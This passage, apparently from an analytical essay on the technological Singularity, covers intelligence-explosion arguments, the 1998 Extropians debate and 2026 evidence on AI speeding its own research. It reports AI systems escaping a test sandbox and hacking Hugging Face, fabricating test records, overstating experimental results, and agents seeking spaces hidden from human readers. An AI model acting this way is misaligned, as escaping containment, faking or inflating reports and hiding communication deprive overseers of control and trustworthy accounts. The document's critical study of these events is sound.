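The population data give a rare view of how long people take to notice that a long acceleration has ended. Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* puts the peak at 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, only three years after the paper appeared. By 2020 growth was below 1 per cent, while the formula required more than 14 per cent. Yet in 1987 Umpleby, who kept a list of later checks on the formula, published one titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". He was right about the total, but the growth rate had peaked 24 years earlier. The growth rate or the doubling time is therefore a better test of whether an acceleration is continuing than the total, which can stay on the curve for decades after the process behind it has changed.

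Kelly doubted that people could recognise a turn in the other direction either. In The Technium, he imagined a caveman by a fire announcing to his companions that they are talking. They have no idea what he means. Language transformed human life, but the people who acquired it did so gradually and noticed no break. Kelly expected the next such change to feel ordinary while it was happening.

That may be true of a change that takes many generations, as language presumably did, but it is much less plausible for the kind of transition in Hanson's model. Everyone would notice within a month or two if the economy were doubling every two weeks, even though they could not have predicted it from earlier growth figures.

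## The argument from machines that improve machines

Good and Vinge proposed a cause for the next speedup, something that curves fitted to past growth do not identify. They argued that once machines can do research as well as people, those machines can do research on machines, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. That is why Vinge expected the human era to end "shortly after" the first superhuman intelligence.

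### Good's argument in steps

The idea is older than Good's 1965 paper. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) lists Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and a 1959 first version of Good's argument.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers who managed that could probably build one with a baby's intelligence at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton" for a little more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than it ever had. He guessed 1978 as the date.

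The 1965 version leaves out the lizard and comes closer to a proof:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can. People designed this one, so it can design something better than itself.
4. The better machine is also a better designer, so the same reasoning applies to it.

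Good concluded that people would need to make only the first of these machines, and that human intelligence would be left "far behind".

If one grants the premises, the steps establish a rising sequence, but a rising sequence need not explode. The numbers 1, 1½, 1¾, 1⅞ and so on rise forever without reaching 2. The argument also doesn't specify how long each step takes, so it is compatible with a century between one machine and the next. Step 3 is weaker than it looks, because Good compared the machine with any one person, while thousands of people work together to design a computer. A machine might be better than any one of them and still work more slowly than the whole group.

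In 1962, Good had wondered whether a brain above a certain size would become impossible to organise, as some businesses and countries do. He considered it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling near the level of routine work. If it did, he looked to specially bred human geniuses to break through. He also worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it enlarge itself instead.

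### Vinge's three simulators

Vinge used an analogy to explain why the steps in Good's argument would be quick. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, in which the test of a change is whether the animal lives or dies. In Vinge's phrase, "the world acts as its own simulator". People can run the test in their heads. For example, someone can imagine crossing a flooded river and decide against it, whereas natural selection could produce the same caution only after people had drowned. Vinge reckoned that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Computers can run such simulations faster than brains can, so he expected another jump of the same kind.

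Vinge's analogy works for problems that a simulation can settle. Chess programs and chip-design software do replace slow trials with quick ones. But a simulation is only as good as the knowledge built into it, and people get much of that knowledge from experiments that can't be hurried. The analogy also rests on a single earlier jump, from natural selection to human imagination, which is little evidence for estimating the size of the next. Vinge said in 1998 that he argued for near-vertical progress "mostly by analogy".

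### Two years, one year, six months

A more precise argument appeared on the Extropians list in November 1996. Hanson had written that nobody knew whether smarter beings would improve themselves faster, because the task might get harder more quickly than they got smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen and later a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied with some arithmetic. Computer power doubles every two years. If the researchers themselves run on the computers, it doubles every two years of *their* time, and their time speeds up with each doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and so on:

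2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Yudkowsky wrote that computer power would therefore reach infinity four years after the computers doing the research reach human equivalence. The speed after t years is 4/(4 − t) times the starting speed, a hyperbola like the one von Foerster fitted to population. After ten doublings, only about a day and a half of the four years remains.

Hanson answered the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still had to show that the doublings depend on the researchers' subjective time.

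The series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Suppose instead that each one takes r times as much work as the one before. The doublings then last 2, r, r²/2 years and so on, and as long as r is below 2 they add up to:

4/(2 − r) years

With r at 1.5, the infinity comes after eight years instead of four. With r at 2, every doubling takes two years, as in ordinary Moore's law. Above 2, progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster.

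Some evidence about r comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020), which estimated that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over some twenty doublings, that means each doubling took about 15 per cent more work than the one before, which would stretch Yudkowsky's four years to a little under five. So if chip research kept getting harder at its past rate, that alone would not stop the runaway.

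The other assumption, that only the researchers' thinking takes time, is more doubtful, because somebody also has to build the factory, run the experiment and wait for the result. Suppose this work takes six months of each two-year doubling, and faster thinking does not shorten it. The doublings then last 24 months, 15, 10½, just over 8, and approach six. Doubling every six months would still be four times the old pace and would transform the computer industry, but it is exponential growth, which never reaches infinity.

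Yudkowsky opened his essay *Staring into the Singularity* with the series. In the version Papworth quotes on a blog, hardware trends and an estimate of the brain give 2021, while a version Hanson quoted in 1998 has computers reaching human equivalence around 2035.

### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, one of the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field, had worked out a more careful version in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with the human community as 1. He let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers:

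dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Under the first equation, spending adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. Under the second, computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4, so that the human community on its own would halve the cost of computing every four years. Combining the two gives:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c², the community grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive R. This takes about 11 years if a year's spending at the starting price buys a tenth of a community, and about 21½ years if it buys a hundredth.

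He then estimated that ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 billion in 1985 and, if costs kept halving at the rate he assumed, about $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the infinity in about 2036, if somebody had meanwhile found a general theory of problem solving. He thought that could take anywhere from one to fifty years.

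Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show where the equations stop being valid, so he did not expect anything to become infinite. He estimated instead that the scientific community would become at least 100 times as large. He asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, lasers, computers and the rest of a century's inventions all arriving in one year.

In the 11-year case of his model, the community takes more than five years to double and reaches ten times its original size only about a year before the end. In Yudkowsky's series, the first doubling takes exactly as long as the doublings before it. Someone living through the first years of either runaway could hardly tell it from the old trend by looking at the total.

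### The 1998 debate on timing

Hanson's discussion of Vinge's idea, and the two weeks of debate that followed on the Extropians list, tested these arguments more thoroughly than anything else at the time. Much of it concerned how soon superhuman machines would appear and how fast they would remake the world. On 7 September Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that both might happen, given another billion years. He wanted to know why Vinge expected the machines within decades and the remaking within a few years of that.

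The only argument he could find was the simulation analogy, which he took to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking speed up. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. He also pointed out that computer processors had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress, at least as economists measure it.

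The history of slow brains and fast progress shows that other things matter, such as language and trade, but not whether faster thinkers would also help. The history of processors is a better objection because it concerns the change Vinge was relying on. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, suggested that computers' speed hardly showed because they still did a tiny share of the world's thinking, and that this would change once they did most of it. Hanson replied that even then, total computing power would double about every two years at its current growth rate, and he doubted that this was fast enough for Vinge's argument.

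Finney's answer is reasonable, but if the effect appears only past the threshold, nothing measured before then can count for or against it.

In his written critique, Hanson also disputed that intelligence raises growth rates at all. A faster or cleverer thinker makes some kinds of work cheaper, and output jumps once. For output to keep growing faster, people have to keep finding improvements, and they usually make the easy ones first. Students learn the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Better computers had made chip engineers much "smarter" without accelerating Moore's law, because the chips had also become harder to design.

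The philosopher Max More had no doubt that somebody would build human-level AI, but he doubted that it would quickly lead to superhuman intelligence, as Vinge expected. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not used it to make themselves much smarter. Running a mind faster would not help enough, because a dog that thinks very fast is still a dog, as Vinge himself had said. A fast human-level mind would still have to wait for experiments and work with slower people, companies and institutions. More noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

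More's point about waiting is the same one that the six months in the factory illustrate, and it is the strongest objection anyone made in the debate. Vinge did not really answer it. He described a future in which software never gets good enough for human-level AI, which More had not predicted, and on speed he referred back to the simulation analogy. He came closer in his reply to another contributor, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, saying that superhuman beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend on the people left behind. That would remove the human delays, but someone or something would first have to build the infrastructure at the old speed.

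On 16 September Vinge restated his position to the list in two sentences. He wrote that superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that progress after that would be harder to understand than past progress. He did not mention speed in either sentence. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle", and complained that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about timing.

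### Yudkowsky's defence

That left Yudkowsky, who was willing to defend them. He named Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler as others who shared his view, and said he did not care about economic growth rates. He expected machines to go very quickly from about five times human intelligence to billions of times. Hanson asked what "billions of times" meant, since computers already beat people by that much at arithmetic. He suggested measuring intelligence by the income it could earn, and he wanted numbers instead of words like "rapidly".

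Hanson also objected to the shrinking series. He argued that if the doubling time depends on how much thinking goes into computer research, it should have fallen as the industry hired more people, but it had not obviously done so. He also did not expect that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve it. This objection applies more to adding researchers than to speeding them up, because a faster researcher has no extra colleagues to coordinate with. Another subscriber, Damien Sullivan, observed that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. The two-year doubling therefore already depended on help from computers, contrary to Yudkowsky's assumption that it came from unaided human minds, and the feedback so far had been exponential rather than explosive.

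Yudkowsky replied that the series was only an illustration and did not describe a plausible situation. He called it pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. He argued instead that once technology can improve intelligence, the human rate of progress no longer applies. With a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project and computing power equal to a brain, he thought he could produce a superhuman scientist within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

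Nobody gave Yudkowsky the project, so his forecast remains untested. The arithmetic of the four-year series rests on stated assumptions that a critic can attack one at a time, but he based his estimate of an hour to a year on his "amateur's grasp of fast infrastructures", meaning technologies such as nanotechnology that might quickly produce huge amounts of computing power. He later wrote that the kind of Singularity he worked on "has little to do with Moore's Law". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he recast the question as one about returns, meaning how much additional intelligence a machine gets by using its present intelligence to improve itself. He called this an open problem, which was close to what Hanson had told him in 1996.

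Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in 2008. They discussed an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need an invention on the scale of the first animal brains.

### Which takeoff Vinge expected

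Vinge's distinction between a hard takeoff of a few hundred hours and a soft one of decades marks how far apart the two sides were. In September 1998 he said which he thought likelier. Admitting that it was "really foolish" to bet, Vinge ranked the possibilities from most to least likely:

1. a very hard takeoff, through large numbers of small networked processors;
2. no Singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complexity;
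3. people made superhuman by their computers, tied with "Metaman", a worldwide organism of people and machines that he expected to emerge gently.

He thought the two most likely outcomes were the fastest possible Singularity and no Singularity at all. He hoped for a soft takeoff because it would be much safer. He most feared a hard takeoff during an arms race, with two countries taking bigger and bigger chances in the final hours.

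A hard takeoff would also give the least warning. In 1993 Vinge thought the triggering event might surprise even the researchers, and he imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. On that view, growth figures may show no early signs, which makes the claim of a hard takeoff very hard to refute in advance.

### Sixteen years or "shortly after"

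Kurzweil accepted that better computers help design better computers, yet he predicted human-level AI for 2029 and the Singularity for 2045, sixteen years later. In his model, this feedback had been operating since the start of his price-performance chart, so the curve does not bend in 2029. He based the 2045 date on machines reaching a billion times human brainpower, and his hardware projections take another sixteen years after 2029 to reach that level.

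Vinge thought the arrival of superhuman intelligence would change technological progress because people would no longer set its pace. If he was right, machines should reach Kurzweil's billionfold margin over human intelligence well before 2045. If Yudkowsky's series starts in 2029, it reaches infinity in 2033.

Solomonoff's version of the same feedback is much slower. He allowed about ten years for people to build ten thousand copies of the first human-level machine, enough to match the world's computer scientists, and his main case then takes another 11 years. If the first machine arrives in 2029, that gives 2050, later than Kurzweil's date. His timeline differs from Yudkowsky's mostly because he started counting from a single machine, while Yudkowsky started when machines could do all the research.

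The ten-year wait now looks too long, because it was based on the price of hardware, and large AI companies already own enough chips to run many copies of a new model at once. It is harder to say how much of the research those copies can do without people.

### Measurements from 2026

By 2026 researchers could begin to measure whether AI was speeding up its own development. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

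This is what More would have predicted. If people have to attend to 88 per cent of changes, their time limits the pace, however quickly the machines write the rest. This is evidence against a runaway at one laboratory up to that autumn, but it does not show what would happen if that share fell sharply.

A few weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. He told the *Financial Times* that AI systems' contributions to their successors were a significant factor in the company's stronger position and faster releases (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). Both accounts can be true, because AI may do a large part of the work while the work itself gets harder, as happened with chip design, leaving the overall rate unchanged. But the October report is based on an index and the November remark is an executive's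 judgement, so the report deserves more weight on the question of speed.

Epoch AI tested the central step of Good's argument, in which a machine designs a better machine, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

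Those scores are low for a process that is supposed to run without people. But they come from one problem, and a machine that can't invent a training method alone may still save the researchers who use it a good deal of time.

Progress on broader measures of capability has sped up at least once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the combined index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. So the growth rate rose once and then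 held steady, whereas in a runaway it would have kept rising.

The trend may have started to steepen again. At 14 points a year from the 136.6 of OpenAI's o1-mini, it would reach about 167 in November 2026. *The Epoch Brief* for that month reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is about half a year ahead of the trend, which is too little to distinguish a new trend from one unusually good generation of models.

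The strongest sign of acceleration comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before, so METR would have expected the fall to slow.

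A sevenfold change is too large to dismiss, and Good's argument predicts this kind of change. The loss figures alone do not show how much of it came from AI doing the research and how much from people, data or hardware. OpenAI's post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) says an avalanche of AI-made advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. The record also has only one bend so far, and the reasoning models of 2024 produced a bend that straightened out again. If machines are now shortening the time to each improvement, the curve should steepen again after a shorter interval.

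## Signs that the period has already begun

Measurements from AI laboratories cover only a few years and one industry. In 1993, Vinge proposed watching the wider world. He listed symptoms that people would notice as the Singularity approached, and others they would notice if it was not coming. Readers can now compare both lists with the 33 years since.

### Vinge's two lists

In the paper that set out his window, Vinge described three main symptoms of an approaching Singularity:

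- Machines take over higher and higher-level jobs. Truly productive work belongs to an ever smaller elite, and predictions of "true technological unemployment" finally come true.
- Ideas spread ever faster, and even radical ones quickly become commonplace. He expected this to happen to the idea of the Singularity too.
- Networks of people and machines become more capable. He thought the internet was advancing faster than any other way of combining the two and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

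If no Singularity was coming, Vinge expected hardware to level off in the early 2000s, and in 2003 he added failure with large software as another sign. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, developed this into a future called the "Age of Failed Dreams", much like his earlier "Legacy Software Forever". In this future, customers stop asking for better chips because programmers can't make use of them. Entertainment is superb, but no software can properly exploit the huge databases that exist. Vinge describes ageing nerds in old people's homes in 2040 asking where the Singularity is.

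In *Signs of the Singularity*, an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge (2008) borrowed an image from Hanson to describe the symptom involving jobs. He compared the tasks that only people can do to a continent that automation had flooded until, by the end of the 1900s, only an archipelago remained. He asked whether any of the islands was safe.

### What a sign needs

An event is evidence for a claim only if it is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the size of the effect:

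odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the sign if the claim is true ÷ chance of the sign if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the runaway process has begun, and then a company releases an impressive new AI model. If such a release had a 90 per cent chance of happening during a runaway and an 80 per cent chance under ordinary rapid progress, the estimate rises only to 11 per cent. If the chance under ordinary rapid progress was only 9 per cent, the estimate rises to 53 per cent.

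A usable sign must also be stated in advance, because so much happens in any year that people can always find something striking afterwards. And it must be measurable, or people who disagree about the Singularity will also disagree about whether the sign has appeared. Vinge stated his symptoms in advance but gave no numbers for them.

### White-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published a report on a shortfall in white-collar jobs. The United States has 1.5 million fewer of these jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report points to AI as a possible cause.

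This is the direction Vinge predicted, but AI can't fully explain it, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few employers could have reorganised their offices around it. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom would also have reduced white-collar hiring. Even if AI caused the whole gap of 1.5 million, that is only about 1 per cent of American jobs, and earlier waves of automation removed more without leading to a Singularity.

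Technological unemployment in Vinge's sense would mean that displaced people could not find other work, but the rest of the economy is still hiring. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) project that the United States could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They expect more than 70 per cent of the declining employment to be in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce, mainly in office support, retail and transport. That would be nearly the opposite of Vinge's symptom, in which automation moves up towards the best jobs. Their projection depends heavily on how quickly employers adopt the technology, and they estimate that between 6 million and 16 million workers may have to change occupation.

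### Open problems in mathematics

The evidence that machines are taking over higher-level work is much stronger in mathematics. In 1993 Vinge mentioned symbolic maths programs as tools that spare people low-level drudgery. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's model Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

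On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

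In October OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes how an internal model found the core algorithm with no human input.

These results would be astonishing in the Age of Failed Dreams, so they are strong evidence against that future. They are weaker evidence for a Singularity rather than ordinary rapid progress, because mathematics suits machines unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can try huge numbers of ideas and quickly learn which ones work. Chess has the same advantage, and Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 did not lead to wider upheaval. Vinge's 2007 definition required creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", but most intellectual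 work has nothing like a proof checker.

The comparison with chess is limited, though, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while mathematics is useful throughout science and engineering, including AI research. If machines that can prove famous theorems make no difference to other fields over the next few years, that will be good evidence that their skill is as narrow as Deep Blue's was.

### Large software and better chips

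In 2007 the evidence seemed to favour Vinge's list of counter-symptoms, the signs that no Singularity was coming. The Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted his talk that year, noted in its summary that enormous software projects had already failed at the FBI, the US tax authority and air traffic control. The speed of individual processors had also stopped rising.

In his USENIX talk two years earlier, Vinge had expected some hardware to keep improving even if the rest levelled off, especially simple, repetitive structures such as memory and signal-processing circuits. He associated these mainly with better consumer electronics, but this partial progress was enough for neural networks. Demand for advanced chips has since risen sharply instead of falling, which is strong evidence against the Age of Failed Dreams.

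In the same talk, Vinge listed "the end of software engineering" as a feature of software near the Singularity. He sorted projects into those that can be proved correct mathematically, those with a definite specification that engineers can work through step by step, and "mongo projects", which customers badly want but can describe only vaguely. He expected trained or evolved programs to tackle jobs that step-by-step engineering could not, and to waste far more computing power than the worst programmers of 2005 did.

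By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at some leading companies and could handle very large programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, from Engineer's Codex (2026), describes a similar rebuild at GitHub that produced more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work estimated it would once have taken a team a year or two.

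Ever more spectacular software failures, which Vinge counted as a sign against the Singularity, look much less plausible after this. But a rewrite is one of Vinge's well-specified projects, and an easier test than its size suggests, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. Success with mongo projects, where even the customer can't define success precisely, would be better evidence that software engineering is ending.

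### Ideas and networks

Vinge used his own experience to judge how quickly ideas spread. When he started writing, he could easily think of ideas that took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He had no independent measure of the delay, so nobody can say what it would be today.

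The idea of the Singularity has become commonplace, as he predicted. But that is poor evidence that the idea is true, since ideas can spread because they are exciting or because prominent people promote them.

Networks produced a possible sign in January 2026 with Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages to one another. *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) reports that agents exchanged tips on automating phones, one complained about its human, and another asked for private spaces where people could not read what agents wrote. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the network unprecedented in scale and a computer security nightmare. People may have written some of the most sensational posts or told their agents to write them. Nothing on Moltbook required more than human intelligence.

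The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes are a better example of what Vinge had in mind. Together they did roughly a century of continuous agent work in less than four days and produced something that other people could check. Even so, it might never be clear that a network had become superhuman. In his 2008 essay, Vinge thought that a Singularity arising from people and their networks would be the most open to argument about whether it had happened.

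### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

Several people who run AI companies, and so have a commercial interest in the subject, have announced that the Singularity has arrived or is close. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. Altman's main evidence was that researchers were using AI to develop better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI improves itself, and acknowledged that it differed from an AI updating its own code without human help.

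Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, supported Altman by citing the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program that rewrites its own code. Over 80 generations it raised its score on a coding test from 20 to 50 per cent. This is a real example of self-improvement, but the program changed the tools and instructions around a language model, not the model itself. It also sometimes produced fake records of tests it had not run.

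Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he described as a point of no return (LaPresse, 2026). He also called 2026 "the year of the Singularity" (Electrek, 2026). At the end of January he responded to Moltbook with "Just the very early stages of the singularity", adding that people use much less than a billionth of the Sun's power, a standard by which all of human history so far would count as very early.

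Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more careful when he closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity." He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that the company had chosen the line deliberately. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he also said that AGI (artificial general intelligence, broadly a machine that can do all kinds of intellectual work at a human level) could arrive in four years or sooner, so in his view the decisive machine did not yet exist.

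In July Altman made a stronger claim than he had in 2025. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported that he said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for material that would help them complete the test. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about recent advances, including the hack.

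By December, Altman was saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). He described full recursive self-improvement as a button that people had not yet pushed, and he wanted limits on how fast and how far self-improvement could go.

| Speaker and date | Words | What is open |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | "The takeoff has started" | The runaway process is under way, in "larval" form |
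| Musk, January 2026 | "We have entered the technological singularity" | The runaway process is under way |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | "At the foothills of the singularity" | The preconditions are falling into place |
| Altman, July 2026 | "In the singularity" | The runaway process is under way |
| Musk, July 2026 | "We are in the Singularity" | The runaway process is under way |
| Altman, December 2026 | "On the eve of the singularity" | The preconditions are in place, or nearly so |

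None of them relied on the weakest claim, that the years named in some forecast have begun. Musk's phrase about 2026 comes closest, but he was saying that the event was happening in the current year.

Altman seems to have backtracked between July and December. His first and last statements can be reconciled, because someone falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon before reaching the singularity at its centre. People could likewise be past the point of no return already but still on the eve of the Singularity. The July statement doesn't fit this reading, though Altman may have been using "Singularity" more loosely then, to mean a time of extraordinary progress. His December statement is more specific, since it identifies full self-improvement as the missing step. It also agrees better with Axios's August report that people were still choosing research goals, checking results and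 running the computers that train the models.

The Hugging Face hack is a weak sign for a similar reason. Vinge argued in 1993 that people could not keep a superhuman mind locked up, so we should expect escapes if such minds exist. But software that is just good at hacking can also escape through a badly secured boundary. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson, a director at the Info-Tech Research Group, says that a Singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models in the hack were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

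### A period without a first day

Nobody fixed a threshold before making these declarations. Sanders points out that the Singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, so people can read almost any event as a sign of it. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that under Altman's view, each new ability could count as further evidence that the transformation has arrived. A lack of dramatic change fits that view just as well. In 2025 Altman found the takeoff "much less weird than it seems like it should be" and explained that in a Singularity "wonders become routine, and then table stakes."

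By Bayes' rule, if a year with a great breakthrough makes it more probable that the runaway has begun, an ordinary year without one must make it less probable. Someone who would have declared that the runaway had begun after either year is not using the year's events as evidence.

Defenders can answer that a gradual change has no sharp beginning. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in the same 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum* that the Singularity would be a period, not an event, in which machines become more intelligent from one generation to the next. Vinge (2005) likewise expected that people might dispute exactly when a soft takeoff began and ended. The Industrial Revolution happened even though no historian can name the day it started. Hassabis expects people to recognise the foothills only when they look back in ten years' time (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

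They are right that nobody should have to name a day, but a gradual change can still be measured while it is happening. Hassabis also said at Stanford that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, this larger change would take about a decade, and ordinary statistics on output, wages and health should show it well before the decade ended.

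Such measurements would not help with the hard takeoff that Vinge feared, which might come without warning. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a passage from his 2008 essay in which one successful experiment transforms the world within hours. If he was right, signs such as automated mathematics can show that the preconditions are developing, but not that the takeoff has started.

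### Tests that could count

A few writers proposed tests in advance. The Crooked Timber blog post *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) anticipated the question that Nordhaus later studied, whether industries improving at the pace of Moore's law would make up a growing share of the economy. Its example was digital communications, where the rate of technical progress jumped around 1990 from 4 or 5 per cent a year to about 70 per cent. A few years of growth at that rate across the economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant.

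That is a good sign to watch for, since economists already measure growth and ordinary progress has never produced anything close to 70 per cent a year. World output grew by about 3 per cent in 2025, so the sign had not appeared. But in December 2026, Altman predicted that AI would make things so cheap that GDP might fall even as people's lives improved a great deal. This could happen, because official statistics miss much of the value of things that become nearly free. If GDP could either soar or fall during a Singularity, it can't show whether one has begun.

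Brooks's 2008 article named four abilities that a true artificial general intelligence would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought building a machine with all four might take ten years or a hundred. Language models passed the language test some years ago. Progress on dexterity has been slower, and in 2025 Altman still expected robots that could do tasks in the real world no earlier than 2027. A machine with all four abilities would be a useful sign that the preconditions for runaway self-improvement are in place, but it would not show that the process had begun, because children have these abilities without redesigning themselves.

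Another test from the same issue, for machine consciousness, was stated in advance and easy to check, but a machine could pass it without being conscious. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi suggested showing a machine a picture and asking for a concise description of the scene. No program of the time came close to passing. AI models now do this easily, and people still disagree about whether any of them is conscious, because training on captioned pictures was enough to produce the skill.

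Altman's December interview also contains a more promising test, his prediction that AI would end the common cold. Anyone could tell whether that had happened, and medicine has failed to do it for so long that ordinary progress is unlikely to achieve it in the next few years. But he gave no date, so the prediction would not be proven wrong if people kept catching colds.

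## How dated predictions have turned out

Since the 1950s, people have predicted what year human-level machines would arrive, and enough of those years have passed to judge how accurate the forecasts were.

### The 2012 database

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with human-level abilities. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute analysed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012).

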